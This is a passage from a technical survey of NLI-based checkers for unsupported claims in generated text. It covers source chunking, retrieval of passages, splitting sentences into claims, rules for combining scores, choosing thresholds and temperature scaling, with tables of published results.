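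The test set for SCALE contains summaries of 52 television scripts, which average about 6,000 tokens and 309 utterances. To check one summary sentence, SCALE needs about 12 passes per script, while a method that scores each utterance needs about 309. The table reports accuracy as ROC-AUC, the chance that a supported sentence gets a higher score than an unsupported one, so random guessing would score 50%. The times are for the whole test, with one pair processed at a time. QAFactEval, a slower type of checker, generates questions from the summary and compares the answers with the source.

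| Checker | ROC-AUC | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| SeNtLI | 42.2% | 12,688 |
| SummaC-Conv | 50.9% | 1,153 |
| QAFactEval | 73.5% | 12,132 |
| SCALE, base model | 69.5% | 678 |
| SCALE, large model | 76.1% | 1,991 |

These results do not isolate the effect of chunk size, because the checkers also use different models. SeNtLI's score is below that of random guessing, which suggests that something besides short premises went wrong. A test in which Lattimer and colleagues changed only SCALE's chunk size provides better evidence. Accuracy rose steeply and running time fell steeply until the chunks reached about 1,000 tokens. The DocNLI model cannot take chunks of that size, but the trend suggests it should use as much of its 512-token window as possible.

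Larger chunks also leave fewer chances for a mistaken high score. A 400-sentence source makes about 25 chunks. If each chunk had the same 0.5% chance of a false accept as a single sentence, an unsupported claim would pass 12% of the time, compared with 87% when each sentence is scored separately. The chance is probably higher for a chunk, though, because it shares more words with the claim.

A reviewer can find the sentence that supports a claim by searching the chunks. SCALE divides the source into two halves, scores both, keeps the better half and repeats until one sentence is left. For a source of 400 sentences, this takes about 9 rounds and 18 passes. On the television scripts, the large model found the utterances that annotators had marked as relevant with a recall of 46%, compared with 34% for SeNtLI, and took 4.7 seconds per search instead of 35. But the search can fail at the first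 step if the wrong half gets the higher score.

A cut between chunks can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. To avoid this, *Enoki* (2026), a system for finding unsupported claims, makes each chunk as long as the model's window allows and overlaps neighboring chunks by one sentence.

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, avoid choosing a single chunk size. Their system, HallDetect, divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which makes 31 chunks in total, and computes

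score = maxₖ P(entailment | k, h) − maxₖ P(contradiction | k, h)

over all chunks k. The cost never exceeds 31 passes per claim, but the chunks grow with the document. In a news article of 750 words, the smallest has about 47 words, or roughly two sentences. In a source of 32,000 tokens, the smallest has 2,000 tokens, so the short premises that the method is meant to include are gone.

It is unclear whether chunks should follow the document's own divisions. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) tested MiniCheck, a language model trained for fact checking, on eight sets of summaries of long sources. Its balanced accuracy averaged 59.6% with its usual fixed-size chunks and 63.3% when each chunk was a whole article or section. But GPT-4o, a general language model, scored higher on six of those sets with chunks of 1,024 tokens (59.6%)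 than with natural divisions (52.8%).

The GPT-4o figures are not very stable, though. In the main results, the same natural divisions average 58.3% on the same six datasets. Chunks of 8,192 tokens, which would hold many of these sources whole, scored 51.0%, while the undivided source scored 59.4%. Small differences between chunk sizes in this test therefore mean little.

### Retrieving the closest passages

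Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, score only the parts of the source that most resemble the generated sentence. The procedure has four steps:

1. Use a small model to turn every source sentence and the generated sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Find the three source sentences whose embeddings are closest to that of the generated sentence.
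3. Add the sentence before and the sentence after each of them, to make three passages.
4. Score the generated sentence against each passage and keep the highest score.

The summary's score is the mean of the scores of its sentences. The program computes the source embeddings once and can reuse them for every generated sentence. Bishop and colleagues used BARTScore, which measures how likely a language model is to produce the sentence after reading the passage, but an NLI model can replace it.

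They compared the results with human judgments on 90 summaries of 30 scientific articles. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Passages scored | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| None (one pass over the truncated source) | 0.440 |
| Closest 1 | 0.605 |
| Closest 3 | 0.610 |
| Closest 11 | 0.590 |
| All | 0.575 |

Scoring all passages took 134 seconds for 15 summaries, while scoring only the closest three took 8. Scoring all passages also agreed slightly less well with people, which is expected if each extra passage is another chance for a mistaken high score. The decline is much smaller than in the calculation with 400 sentences, but tau measures only the ranking of summaries, and scores that are too high for all of them would not change it. Removing the neighboring sentences made little difference, giving a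 tau of 0.605.

The test favors retrieval because the annotators judged each sentence against two passages that a similar search had picked out, rather than against the whole article. In another dataset, where annotators considered the full article, tau was only 0.29, compared with 0.22 for BARTScore on the truncated source.

Retrieval fails when the search misses the evidence. On ContractNLI, similarity identified evidence less reliably than NLI scores did, so a filter may need more than three passages for contracts. The three closest passages are also the most likely to mislead the model, since they share the most with the claim. A claim that depends on several distant passages will still get a low score, because the procedure scores each passage separately. Joining them into one premise, as in reranking, would help if the search has found them all.

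### Whether one long pass is better

By 2026, checkers could accept much longer inputs than RoBERTa. Liu and colleagues extended the window of an encoder, the same general type of model as RoBERTa, from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) reports that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the version of MiniCheck that Wan and colleagues tested, also has a 32,000-token window. General language models accept longer inputs still. The sources in *LongNovel* (2026), a test for errors in summaries of novels, are up to about 100,000 tokens long.

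A model may accept a long input without using it well. Liu and colleagues hid words in long texts and had their encoder predict them from an earlier mention. It did so reliably when the mention was up to about 2,000 tokens away but struggled at 4,000 or more. Lengthening the window also made the encoder somewhat worse on short documents. Its F1 for marking individual unsupported words was 0.53, compared with 0.62 for an existing checker with an 8,000-token window. Liu and colleagues argue that splitting a source often fails, but they compared their encoder only with truncation, not with taking the maximum over chunks.

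On news articles, the answer depends on the NLI model. Laban and colleagues scored each summary sentence against either the whole article or its separate sentences, and took the maximum in the second case. These are the balanced accuracies:

| NLI training data | Whole article | Separate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 57.4% | 70.3% |
| MNLI and VitaminC | 73.1% | 72.1% |

VitaminC contains pairs from Wikipedia edits in which a small change reverses whether the text supports a claim. With this extra training, the model no longer benefited from splitting. But the articles average only about 680 tokens, so the result could differ for a contract or report.

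In the most direct comparison on longer sources, Wan and colleagues found that GPT-4o had an average balanced accuracy of 64.1% when given the whole source and 63.3% when using the highest score among its parts. That difference is too small to matter. The sources in three of the eight datasets have no internal divisions, so GPT-4o apparently received the same text in both settings, yet its accuracy on those datasets differed by 1.6 to 3.9 points.

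The single pass was cheaper, at $37 compared with $80 for all the tests, but its accuracy depended on the order of the text. In one dataset, each source is a set of news articles in random order. Moving the most relevant articles to the front raised accuracy from 52.2% to 60.0%. The maximum of separate article scores does not depend on the articles' order, so Wan and colleagues recommend splitting. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer language models may handle long inputs better.

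Speed does not clearly favor either splitting a long source or processing it whole. Encoders like RoBERTa compare every token with every other, so this part of the work quadruples when the input doubles. With splitting, Schuster and colleagues note, computation grows only in proportion to the length. But very short inputs use the hardware inefficiently. With batches of inputs, Liu and colleagues' encoder took 2.1 milliseconds for 512 tokens, 10.9 for 8,000 and 63 for 24,000. At these speeds, a 24,000-token source would take about 100 milliseconds in chunks of 512 tokens, 63 in one pass, and 33 in three chunks of 8,000.

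Checkers with long context windows can reasonably process the whole source in one pass instead of chunking it, but the evidence does not show that this is more accurate. Enoki and HallDetect, both from 2026, still split the source.

### Choosing by length

Schuster and colleagues recommend a single pass when the claim is short and the source fits in the window, and splitting the source when it does not fit. The results for SCALE and LongDocFACTScore allow a more detailed rule for the DocNLI model, but its boundaries are approximate because no test has compared all five procedures with this model.

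- **Up to about 450 tokens:** use the whole source as one premise. This leaves room for the generated sentence.
- **About 450 to 5,000 tokens:** use chunks of about 450 tokens with an overlap of one or two sentences, and take the highest score. This needs at most about 13 passes per sentence.
- **More than 5,000 tokens:** retrieve the three to five closest passages with their neighboring sentences, and score each one. If none passes, join the best of them into one premise and score the sentence again, in case its evidence is spread over several places.
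- **More than 5,000 tokens, with evidence that is often scattered:** use a checker with a longer window. Give it the whole source if it fits, and compare the results with those for chunks of about 1,000 tokens on a sample that people have labeled.

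## Dividing the generated text and combining the sentence scores

The hypothesis can be a whole passage, a single sentence, or one claim within a sentence. Checking smaller units locates errors more precisely, but it takes more passes of the NLI model and removes context that a reader of the full text would have.

### Passage, sentence or claim

A single score for a passage can hide errors. Laban and colleagues' model, for example, gave a score of 0.91 to a summary with one unsupported sentence. In *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, Zhong and Litman (2025) ran a version of MiniCheck on five sets of summaries, with average source lengths from 670 to 4,600 words. The average ROC-AUC was 55.8% when MiniCheck scored each summary whole, and 68.0% when it scored each sentence separately and the scores were averaged. Part of this gain may have another cause, because ROC-AUC also rose from 75.0% to 79.6%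 on XSum, whose news summaries nearly all have only one sentence.

A single score for a sentence may also fail to reveal that only part of it is wrong. The library notice supports the first half of "The reading group is meeting in the town hall, and the roof repairs will take six months" but contradicts the second. An NLI model might give this sentence 0.55, the same score it might give an entirely correct but oddly worded sentence. If a program splits the sentence at "and", the halves might score 0.98 and 0.03, which shows that the error is in the second half.

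The compound sentence could also score high enough to pass. *CREDENCE* (2026), which describes a system for splitting claims, warns that strong evidence for two claims in a sentence can outweigh a contradiction of the third. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the checker, gives a subtler example from a television discussion. According to one summary sentence, some airlines say they cannot control things like the weather or labor problems, and experts disagree. The transcript supports three of the sentence's four claims. The fourth, that experts disagree about the weather, is wrong because the expert accepts that excuse and rejects only the one about labor.

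How often sentences mix supported and unsupported claims depends on the text. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check biographies by language models against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences had 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences were mixed. But ChatGPT wrote these biographies from memory. Only 6% of sentences were mixed in the answers that Chen and colleagues studied, many of which were written from documents.

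### Sentences cut off from their context

Suppose a generated answer reads "Paul Marsh chaired the library committee. He resigned in May." According to the source, Marsh resigned in July and the treasurer, David Cole, resigned in May. If the filter checks "He resigned in May" alone, the model will probably match "he" with Cole and accept the sentence. With a different source, it might find no clear match and reject a correct sentence. The filter can check the claim properly only after a program replaces "he" with "Paul Marsh".

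*Molecular Facts* (2024) sets two conditions for such rewriting. The new sentence must mean the same on its own as the old one did in context, and it must add as little as possible. For example, "Paul Marsh, who had chaired the committee since 2019, resigned in May" adds too much, because the filter will reject it if the source does not mention 2019, even when the resignation date is right.

Rewriting claims did not improve accuracy in the main test, reported in *MiniCheck*. GPT-4 rewrote the claims in seven datasets using the text before them, changing between 11% and 57% of the claims in each dataset. Average balanced accuracy stayed the same for two of the eight checkers and fell by 0.1 to 1.4 points for the other six. This is probably because the source and the claim were usually about the same people and events, so the checkers could infer what a pronoun referred to. Rewriting should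 matter more when a filter retrieves passages from a long source, because a search for "He resigned in May" contains no name to match.

Another remedy is to give the model the preceding sentences as well. Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found no improvement from adding the text around a claim in *WiCE*, a dataset that pairs Wikipedia sentences with the web articles those sentences cite. They offer the same explanation, that the cited articles were already about the right subject.

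The DocNLI model has no separate input for context. If the preceding sentences go into the hypothesis, an error in one of them can cause the filter to reject a supported sentence. If they go into the premise, the generated text becomes evidence for itself. Replacing the pronoun is therefore safer, though sometimes awkward. Kamoi and colleagues mention a sentence that begins "The fresco is of figures", which would need a long description to identify the fresco.

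### How claim splitting works and fails

Most systems prompt a language model to split sentences into claims. Kamoi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 six examples and the instruction "Segment the following sentence into individual facts," which produced an average of three claims per sentence. Crowdworkers checked the results for 700 sentences and found that the claims covered the whole sentence in 92.3% of cases and that 97.7% of the claims were faithful to it. They found at least one error in 8.6% of the sentences.

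The effect on the filter depends on the kind of error:

- **A missing claim** never gets checked, so an unsupported sentence may pass. Hosseini, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable and Domain-General Abstractive Proposition Segmentation*, found that prompted models tend to extract too few claims.
- **An invented claim** can cause a false reject. Sancheti, Goswami and Srinivasan (2024), in *Post-Hoc Answer Attribution for Grounded and Trustworthy Long Document Comprehension*, report that ChatGPT split a sentence about the founding of The Beer Store in 1927 and added that this happened in Ontario, which the sentence does not mention.
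- **A trivial claim** wastes a pass and makes the text look better supported. From a sentence about Ronnie Van Zant's birthplace, ChatGPT also extracted "Ronnie Van Zant was born."
- **A change of meaning** can cause either error. If "The council denied that the library would close for good" becomes "The library would close for good", the filter checks the opposite of what the council said.

These errors may have little effect on average. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 splits, including five slight changes of meaning and two unresolved pronouns. Correcting the 11 splits by hand changed the scores of the affected passages by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 over all 120.

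An NLI model can also check how well a text has been split into claims. Hosseini and colleagues use the original text as the premise and each claim as the hypothesis, which exposes invented claims. They then join the claims into one premise and test each original sentence against it, which exposes information the claims leave out. They also trained small models that split text about as well as the larger models they learned from, so a filter does not need a large language model for this step.

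The order of the steps matters. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compares the output of several procedures for splitting text into claims with claims that people wrote for 635 sentences. The best procedure rewrote each sentence to stand alone before splitting it. Splitting a whole response at once gave worse results than working sentence by sentence.

### Whether splitting improves the decision

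Kamoi and colleagues tested two sizes of T5, both trained on ANLI, with and without splitting. They combined the claim scores into a sentence score with the harmonic mean, which a low score pulls down sharply. These are the ROC-AUC percentages:

| Test set | T5-Large, whole | T5-Large, split | T5-3B, whole | T5-3B, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 79.2 | 83.3 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| VitaminC, longest claims | 80.2 | 87.2 | 90.6 | 92.8 |
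| PAWS (paraphrases), longest claims | 83.7 | 86.1 | 89.5 | 88.8 |
| XSum summaries | 86.7 | 89.7 | 93.2 | 93.7 |

The smaller model gained between 2.4 and 7.0 points, while the larger one gained at most 3.0 and lost slightly on PAWS. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites other work in which simpler claims also helped weak checkers more than strong ones.

A T5-3B trained on DocNLI also had trouble with whole sentences in WiCE. It classified 74.9% of the separate claims correctly but only 62.8% of the sentences, less than the 67% it would have scored by rejecting every sentence. The test was unusually hard for such a model because Kamoi and colleagues had removed all sentences whose claims a DocNLI-trained RoBERTa accepted.

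Sancheti and colleagues tested splitting with the released DocNLI model. Their system finds the source sentences that support each sentence of an answer. ChatGPT splits the answer sentence into claims, and the DocNLI model scores each claim against single source sentences. The system starts with the highest-scoring source sentence and keeps adding the sentence that raises the score most, as long as each addition raises it by more than 0.3. Since scores cannot exceed 1, the system never combines more than four sentences.

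The table shows F1 for finding the supporting sentences when the system can select up to four. The Verifiability answers come from AI search engines and have sources of about 130 sentences, while the Hagrid sources average about three passages.

| | Verifiability | Hagrid |
|---|---|---|
| Neither splitting nor joining | 0.243 | 0.494 |
| Splitting the answer sentence | 0.276 | 0.752 |
| Joining source sentences | 0.411 | 0.783 |
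| Both | 0.499 | 0.801 |

Joining source sentences helped more than splitting did, but splitting added 9 points on the longer sources. When the system could name only one sentence, splitting lowered F1 on Hagrid from 0.782 to 0.768. This test measures how well the model finds evidence, so it does not directly show how often a filter would decide correctly.

*MiniCheck* reports the strongest evidence against splitting. It tested splitting on nine datasets of mostly machine-written claims, counting a claim as supported only if all its parts passed. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points. Among seven specialized checkers, the changes ranged from a gain of 1.2 points for SummaC-ZS to a loss of 3.3 for SummaC-Conv. Splitting also multiplied the cost by two to four, and *MiniCheck* recommends against it unless it clearly improves accuracy.

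The conflict with WiCE may come from the test material. WiCE leaves out sentences that yield only one claim, and Kamoi and colleagues used the 500 longest claims from VitaminC and PAWS, which are most likely to benefit from being split. The rule for combining the claim scores may matter too. If each claim in a supported sentence has an independent 95% chance of passing, three claims all pass only 86% of the time.

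This strict rule is still the one that fits the definition of a supported sentence. *DeepFact* (2026) uses it to compare checkers that judge claims with checkers that judge sentences. A sentence is contradicted if any of its claims is contradicted, and inconclusive if none is contradicted but at least one is inconclusive. *CREDENCE* describes the same rule in one place and a majority vote in another. A majority vote would accept a sentence with two supported claims and one false one, which defeats the purpose of splitting sentences into claims.

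Splitting a claim can also fail when the evidence isn't matched to each part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that F1 on a set of claims from social media rose by 0.06 when each part of a claim had its own evidence. Repeating the whole claim's evidence for each part made almost no difference on that set, and on another dataset splitting without matched evidence lowered F1 by 0.07. A filter that retrieves passages should therefore run a new search for each part.

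In a test on numerical claims, *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting a claim into yes/no questions made a language model less accurate, mainly because some questions were about side issues. To keep claims connected to their sentence, *The Warrant Gap* (2026) checks each claim again with the full sentence as context. It also requires every name, number, date and qualifier to appear in at least one claim.

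With the DocNLI model, scoring single sentences is a reasonable default, and splitting them is worth testing on text with many compound sentences. Splitting only the sentences that fail would take less compute than splitting all of them, and would show where the errors are. But it would miss the error in a compound sentence that passes because half of it is right.

### Combining scores for a whole passage

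A filter that keeps or drops single sentences can use the sentence scores directly. It needs to combine them into a passage score only when it accepts or rejects a whole answer or chooses between several. The table compares five rules for combining the scores, using invented passages of ten sentences. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the scores, and the harmonic mean is 10 divided by the sum of 1/score.

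| Rule | Nine at 0.98, one at 0.04 | Nine at 0.98, one at 0.45 | Ten at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of sentences above 0.5 | 90% | 90% | 100% |

The mean ranks the passage with a probable error above the one with ten fairly good sentences. It also becomes less sensitive to a single bad sentence as the text gets longer. With 99 sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04, the mean is 0.97. Mujahid and colleagues nevertheless used the mean for all six checkers in their stress test.

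The minimum catches the error but depends entirely on one score. *FIZZ* (2024), a checker that splits summaries into claims, uses the minimum so that a reader can see which claim determined the result. Kamoi and colleagues found the minimum too sensitive to mistakes by the NLI model or the splitter, and chose the harmonic mean as a compromise.

Oukelmoun and colleagues use the geometric mean in HallDetect, except that the whole response gets the worst possible score if the evidence against any claim is at least as strong as the evidence for it. A tiny change in one claim can therefore change the result completely. A filter built on the DocNLI model cannot use this rule directly because the model has no contradiction score.

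Requiring every sentence to pass is costly even with a good filter. Suppose each supported sentence passes 95% of the time and the errors are independent. The chance that all ten sentences in a sound passage pass is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so the filter rejects 40% of sound passages. If each sentence contains three claims with the same pass rate, it rejects 79%. To keep 95% of sound ten-sentence passages, the filter would have to accept 99.5% of supported sentences. Real errors probably cluster in certain passages, such as heavily reworded ones, which would make the loss smaller.

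Allowing one failure reduces the share of sound passages rejected from 40% to 9%, but it lets through many more unsound ones. Suppose a passage has one unsupported sentence, which the filter catches 75% of the time. The passage gets through 16% of the time under the strict rule and 70% of the time if one failure is allowed.

Schuster and colleagues compared the mean and the minimum on Laban and colleagues' benchmark of six summary datasets, using SeNtLI with reranking. The minimum was better on four datasets, by 0.9 to 2.3 points of balanced accuracy, and worse on the other two, by 2.0 and 2.8. Its overall advantage was 0.2 points. However, their version of the mean also subtracts the contradiction score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the mean or the minimum. On the dataset of single-sentence XSum summaries, the minimum did better by 1.5 points even though the mean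 and the minimum are the same for a single sentence. The result therefore gives little reason to prefer either rule.

Min and colleagues use the share of supported claims as their score. It was 42.5% for biographies by InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which can search the web. The biographies contained 26 to 41 claims on average, so rejecting every biography with an unsupported claim would have excluded almost all of them and shown little difference between the systems. However, the share weights all claims equally, and making fewer or safer claims can raise it. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* cites evidence that trivial claims inflate such scores.

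A checker can also estimate the share of supported claims accurately while misjudging individual claims, because false accepts and false rejects cancel out. For ChatGPT's biographies, labeling the claims at random would have given a share within 8.3 points of the true one, while a checker that used a small LLaMA model and retrieved Wikipedia passages was off by 17.1 points.

### Weighting sentences by their place in the text

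Zhong and Litman keep the mean but first adjust each sentence's score according to the structure of the summary. A parser divides the summary into short phrases and arranges them in a tree, with the central points near the root and the supporting details further down. In 3,138 human-checked summary sentences, those with errors tended to be less central and were usually more complex. Of the error-free sentences, 23% consisted of a single phrase, compared with 13% or less for five of the seven error types.

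The adjustment has two steps:

f(sᵢ) = sᵢ^(1 + x̄ − xᵢ)

sᵢ* = f(sᵢ)^(1 + α × hᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the sentence's original score, xᵢ measures how central the sentence is, x̄ is the average of that measure over the summary, and hᵢ is the height of the sentence's own part of the tree. Zhong and Litman set α to 1 after trying values on a separate part of the data. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a larger exponent lowers them. A score of 0.80 drops to 0.45 if the sentence is less central than average by 0.2 and has a height of 2, and rises to 0.84 if the sentence is more central than average by 0.2 and has a height of 0. The adjustment mainly affects sentences with intermediate scores. For example, an original score of 0.98 would fall only to 0.93 in the first case.

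The adjustment was applied to three checkers. AlignScore is based on RoBERTa, and InFusE selects source sentences by their entailment scores. The table gives ROC-AUC percentages before and after the adjustment. The last column is the average over the five sets of summaries, which include summaries of arXiv papers and government reports.

| Checker | arXiv papers | Government reports | Legal opinions | Five-set average |
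|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 77.5 → 81.2 | 87.0 → 87.3 | 73.5 → 76.6 | 65.8 → 65.7 |
| MiniCheck, by sentence | 78.7 → 79.4 | 83.2 → 84.8 | 61.1 → 59.8 | 68.0 → 68.3 |
| InFusE | 68.1 → 74.3 | 84.4 → 84.7 | 63.4 → 66.3 | 60.8 → 62.6 |

The gains are mostly on longer summaries, and some are large, but the legal set has only 50 summaries. Short summaries have little structure to use. The adjustment also made results worse on summaries of several news articles at once, where the checkers had already given many unsupported sentences high scores. Zhong and Litman suggest that the weights should depend on the type of document. The evidence does not justify adding a parser for answers of a few sentences, but parsing is quick enough to try for summaries of reports or scientific papers, since Zhong and Litman's five test sets took only a few minutes to parse.

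## Choosing the threshold

With a threshold of 0.5, the filter accepts a sentence whenever the DocNLI model scores "entail" higher than "not_entail". This threshold is the best choice only if the scores are reliable probabilities and wrongly accepting a sentence is as bad as wrongly rejecting one.

NLI scores are often unreliable. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false or unsupported text from language models, reports that 74% of an NLI model's scores were between 0.9 and 1.0, whether or not the text was sound. The expected calibration error, the average gap between scores and observed frequencies, was 0.368. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would not have changed the decision on any of those 74%.

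### Tuning on labeled examples

Schuster and colleagues tested how much a better threshold helps SeNtLI on DocNLI. They tried thresholds in steps of 0.05 on 500 random pairs from the development set, and 0.95 gave the highest F1. These are the results on the test set, where the score is the one for entailment:

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.220 | 0.800 | 0.345 |
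| 0.95 | about 0.31 | 0.589 | 0.408 |

The precision in the second row follows from the recall and F1. The best threshold may be higher than 0.95, because the next step would have been 1, which no score can exceed.

Tuning the threshold raised F1 by 0.106 on the 500 pairs but by only 0.063 on the test set, so the first figure overestimates the benefit. Some of the difference is chance, since only about 60 of the 500 pairs would have been entailments, and some arises because searching for the best threshold tends to pick one that happens to suit the sample.

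Filters with similar F1 scores can also differ widely in precision and recall. Schuster and colleagues tried another rule that ignores the neutral label and compares only entailment with contradiction. After tuning, its F1 was 0.397, almost as high as in the table, but its recall was 0.807 and its precision only about 0.26. Someone who wants to keep most of the supported text might prefer this rule despite its lower F1.

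A threshold of 0.95 is not a good guide for text that is mostly supported. The figures in the table imply that SeNtLI accepted about 40% of the unsupported pairs at 0.5 and 18% at 0.95. If the error rates were the same on text that is 80% supported, the F1 would be higher at 0.5 (0.84) than at 0.95 (0.72).

### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Chen and colleagues compared four NLI models on the answers they had collected. For each model, they chose an entailment score threshold from eleven values between 0.01 and 0.7.

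| Model | Training data | Premise | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | DocNLI | All documents together | 0.5 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | MNLI, VitaminC | One sentence at a time | 0.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | MNLI, SNLI, ANLI, FEVER | One sentence at a time | 0.1 |
| T5-11B | MNLI, SNLI, FEVER, VitaminC | One sentence at a time | 0.03 |

The T5 model, the most accurate of the four, accepts a sentence even if its highest entailment score is just above 3%. The low thresholds are surprising, because taking the maximum over many sentences should raise scores. One possible reason is that many answer sentences combine facts from several document sentences. This is less of a problem for the DocNLI model, which reads the documents together. The DocNLI result does not show that 0.5 is the right threshold for that model in general, and the search stopped at 0.7, so it could not have found a value like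 0.95.

Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 on the same sentences they used to report the results, because they considered their six sets of answers too small to split. This makes the results look better than a user should expect. Even if two thresholds are equally good in the long run, one will do better on a particular sample by luck, and choosing that one inflates the reported figure.

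The bias is probably small on average, since only one number per model was fitted to about 3,900 sentences. It could matter more for individual datasets. The WebGPT answers contain only about 33 sentences without full support, so classifying one of them differently changes the recall for that class by 3 percentage points.

Testing the threshold on different data from the data used to choose it removes the bias. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), a comparison of inexpensive checkers, uses 1,000 examples to choose each threshold and applies it unchanged to 2,000 others. A user with fewer labeled examples can split them in half, choose the threshold on one half and test it on the other, then swap the halves and average the two test results.

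### Other published thresholds

Researchers have also set thresholds for tasks that resemble filtering:

- Whitehouse, Vania and colleagues (2023), in *WebIE*, matched web sentences with facts from a database, such as a person's birthplace. They used an NLI model to remove facts that the sentence did not express.
- Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, introduced FACTOR, a test of whether language models prefer true sentences to false ones. A language model wrote the false versions, and an NLI model checked that they contradicted the originals.
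- Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative Language Models in Information Extraction as Subjective Question Correction*, looked for facts that a model had extracted correctly but that were missing from the answer key.
- Park and Zubiaga (2026), in *BiCon-Gate*, replaced pronouns in claims from conversations and used NLI scores to decide whether to accept the new wording.

| Source | Score | Threshold | Reason |
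|---|---|---|---|
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Entailment | 0.7 | Similar to earlier work |
| Muhlgay and colleagues, most errors | Contradiction | 0.6 | Best precision on 40 labeled samples with at most 35% removed |
| Muhlgay and colleagues, pronoun errors | Contradiction | 0.3 | A threshold of 0.6 removed 87.5% of them |
| Fan and colleagues | Entailment, combined with a similarity measure | 40th percentile of the scores of correct facts | Requires only known correct facts |
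| Park and Zubiaga, for finding evidence | Weighted mix | 0.50 | Middle of a range with nearly equal results |
| Park and Zubiaga, for judging claims | Weighted mix | 0.70 | Best F1 on validation data |

The threshold of 0.7 in WebIE kept 2.1 million of 4.8 million facts, or 44%. Crowdworkers checked about 21,000 facts from the finished dataset and found 92.1% valid, so the precision was good. But Whitehouse and colleagues do not report how many of the 2.7 million discarded facts were also valid, so readers cannot tell whether a lower threshold would have kept many more valid facts.

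In FACTOR, a high score means that a sentence is false, so its thresholds do not carry over to a filter that uses entailment scores. At a threshold of 0.6, precision was 0.96, equivalent to about one mistake in 26 accepted samples. With so few samples, the true precision could have been as low as 80%. A later check of 954 sentences from the finished benchmark gave stronger evidence, finding that 97.5% to 98.3% were false. Muhlgay and colleagues lowered the threshold for pronoun errors to get more examples, but do not report precision separately for them. Even at 0.3, the filter removed 75% of the sentences with pronoun errors.

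Fan and colleagues' percentile rule can be used without labeling wrong examples. It rejects about 40% of correct facts by design, but it does not control how many wrong ones pass. Fan and colleagues checked 200 accepted facts and found that 80% were correct. On other data, the same rule could give much higher or lower precision.

Park and Zubiaga's score is

0.4 × entailment + 0.2 × similarity + 0.4 × (1 − contradiction)

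The filter runs the NLI model in both directions between the original claim with its conversation and the new wording, then takes the lower entailment score and the higher contradiction score. The two thresholds come from the same kind of score and the same dataset, so only their purpose differs. A search can still find useful evidence when the claim is slightly wrong, but a wrong name can reverse the verdict. Accepting every new wording lowered the complete system's F1 from 22.6 to 20.7, while accepting only those that scored at least 0.70 raised it to 23.2.

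### What each error costs

A threshold should reflect how harmful each kind of error is. Let *a* be the cost of a false accept, *b* the cost of a false reject, and *p* the probability that a sentence is supported. Accepting the sentence has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × b. Accepting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × a < p × b

which is the same as

p > a / (a + b)

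If a false accept and a false reject are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false accept is nine times as bad, as it might be in a leaflet for patients, the threshold is 0.9. If a false reject is four times as bad, for instance because an editor will check everything that passes, the threshold is 0.2.

This formula needs calibrated scores. Without them, a user can try several thresholds on labeled sentences and choose the one with the lowest weighted error total. The earlier filter made 10 false accepts and 16 false rejects among 200 sentences. A stricter threshold might make 4 false accepts and 40 false rejects. If both errors count equally, the totals are 26 and 44, so the original threshold is better. If a false accept counts five times as much as a false reject, the totals are 66 and 60, so the stricter threshold is better.

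Maximizing a standard measure also gives each kind of error a weight, even if nobody chose it. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* uses the Youden index, which is the share of unsupported text that a checker catches minus the share of supported text that it wrongly flags. The threshold with the highest Youden index also has the highest balanced accuracy. If 80% of the sentences are supported, this method gives a false accept four times the weight of a false reject. The two errors have equal weight only when half of the sentences are supported.

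### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a simple way to calibrate scores. It divides the logits by a number T before the softmax, and a T above 1 moves the scores away from 0 and 1. A program finds T by minimizing the average negative logarithm of the score for the correct label on a set of labeled examples.

Park and Zubiaga fitted T = 4.96 for a three-label NLI model on the validation part of DialFact, a collection of claims made in conversations. Such a high value means that the model was very overconfident on this material. In a model with two labels, the same T would change the scores as follows:

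| Original score | Score with T = 4.96 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 0.9999 | 0.86 |

The DocNLI model would need its own T, fitted to text like the text it will check. Park and Zubiaga used a temperature fitted on DialFact, whose labels record whether evidence supports a claim, to adjust scores for whether a new wording keeps a claim's meaning. The scores may be less well calibrated for that second question.

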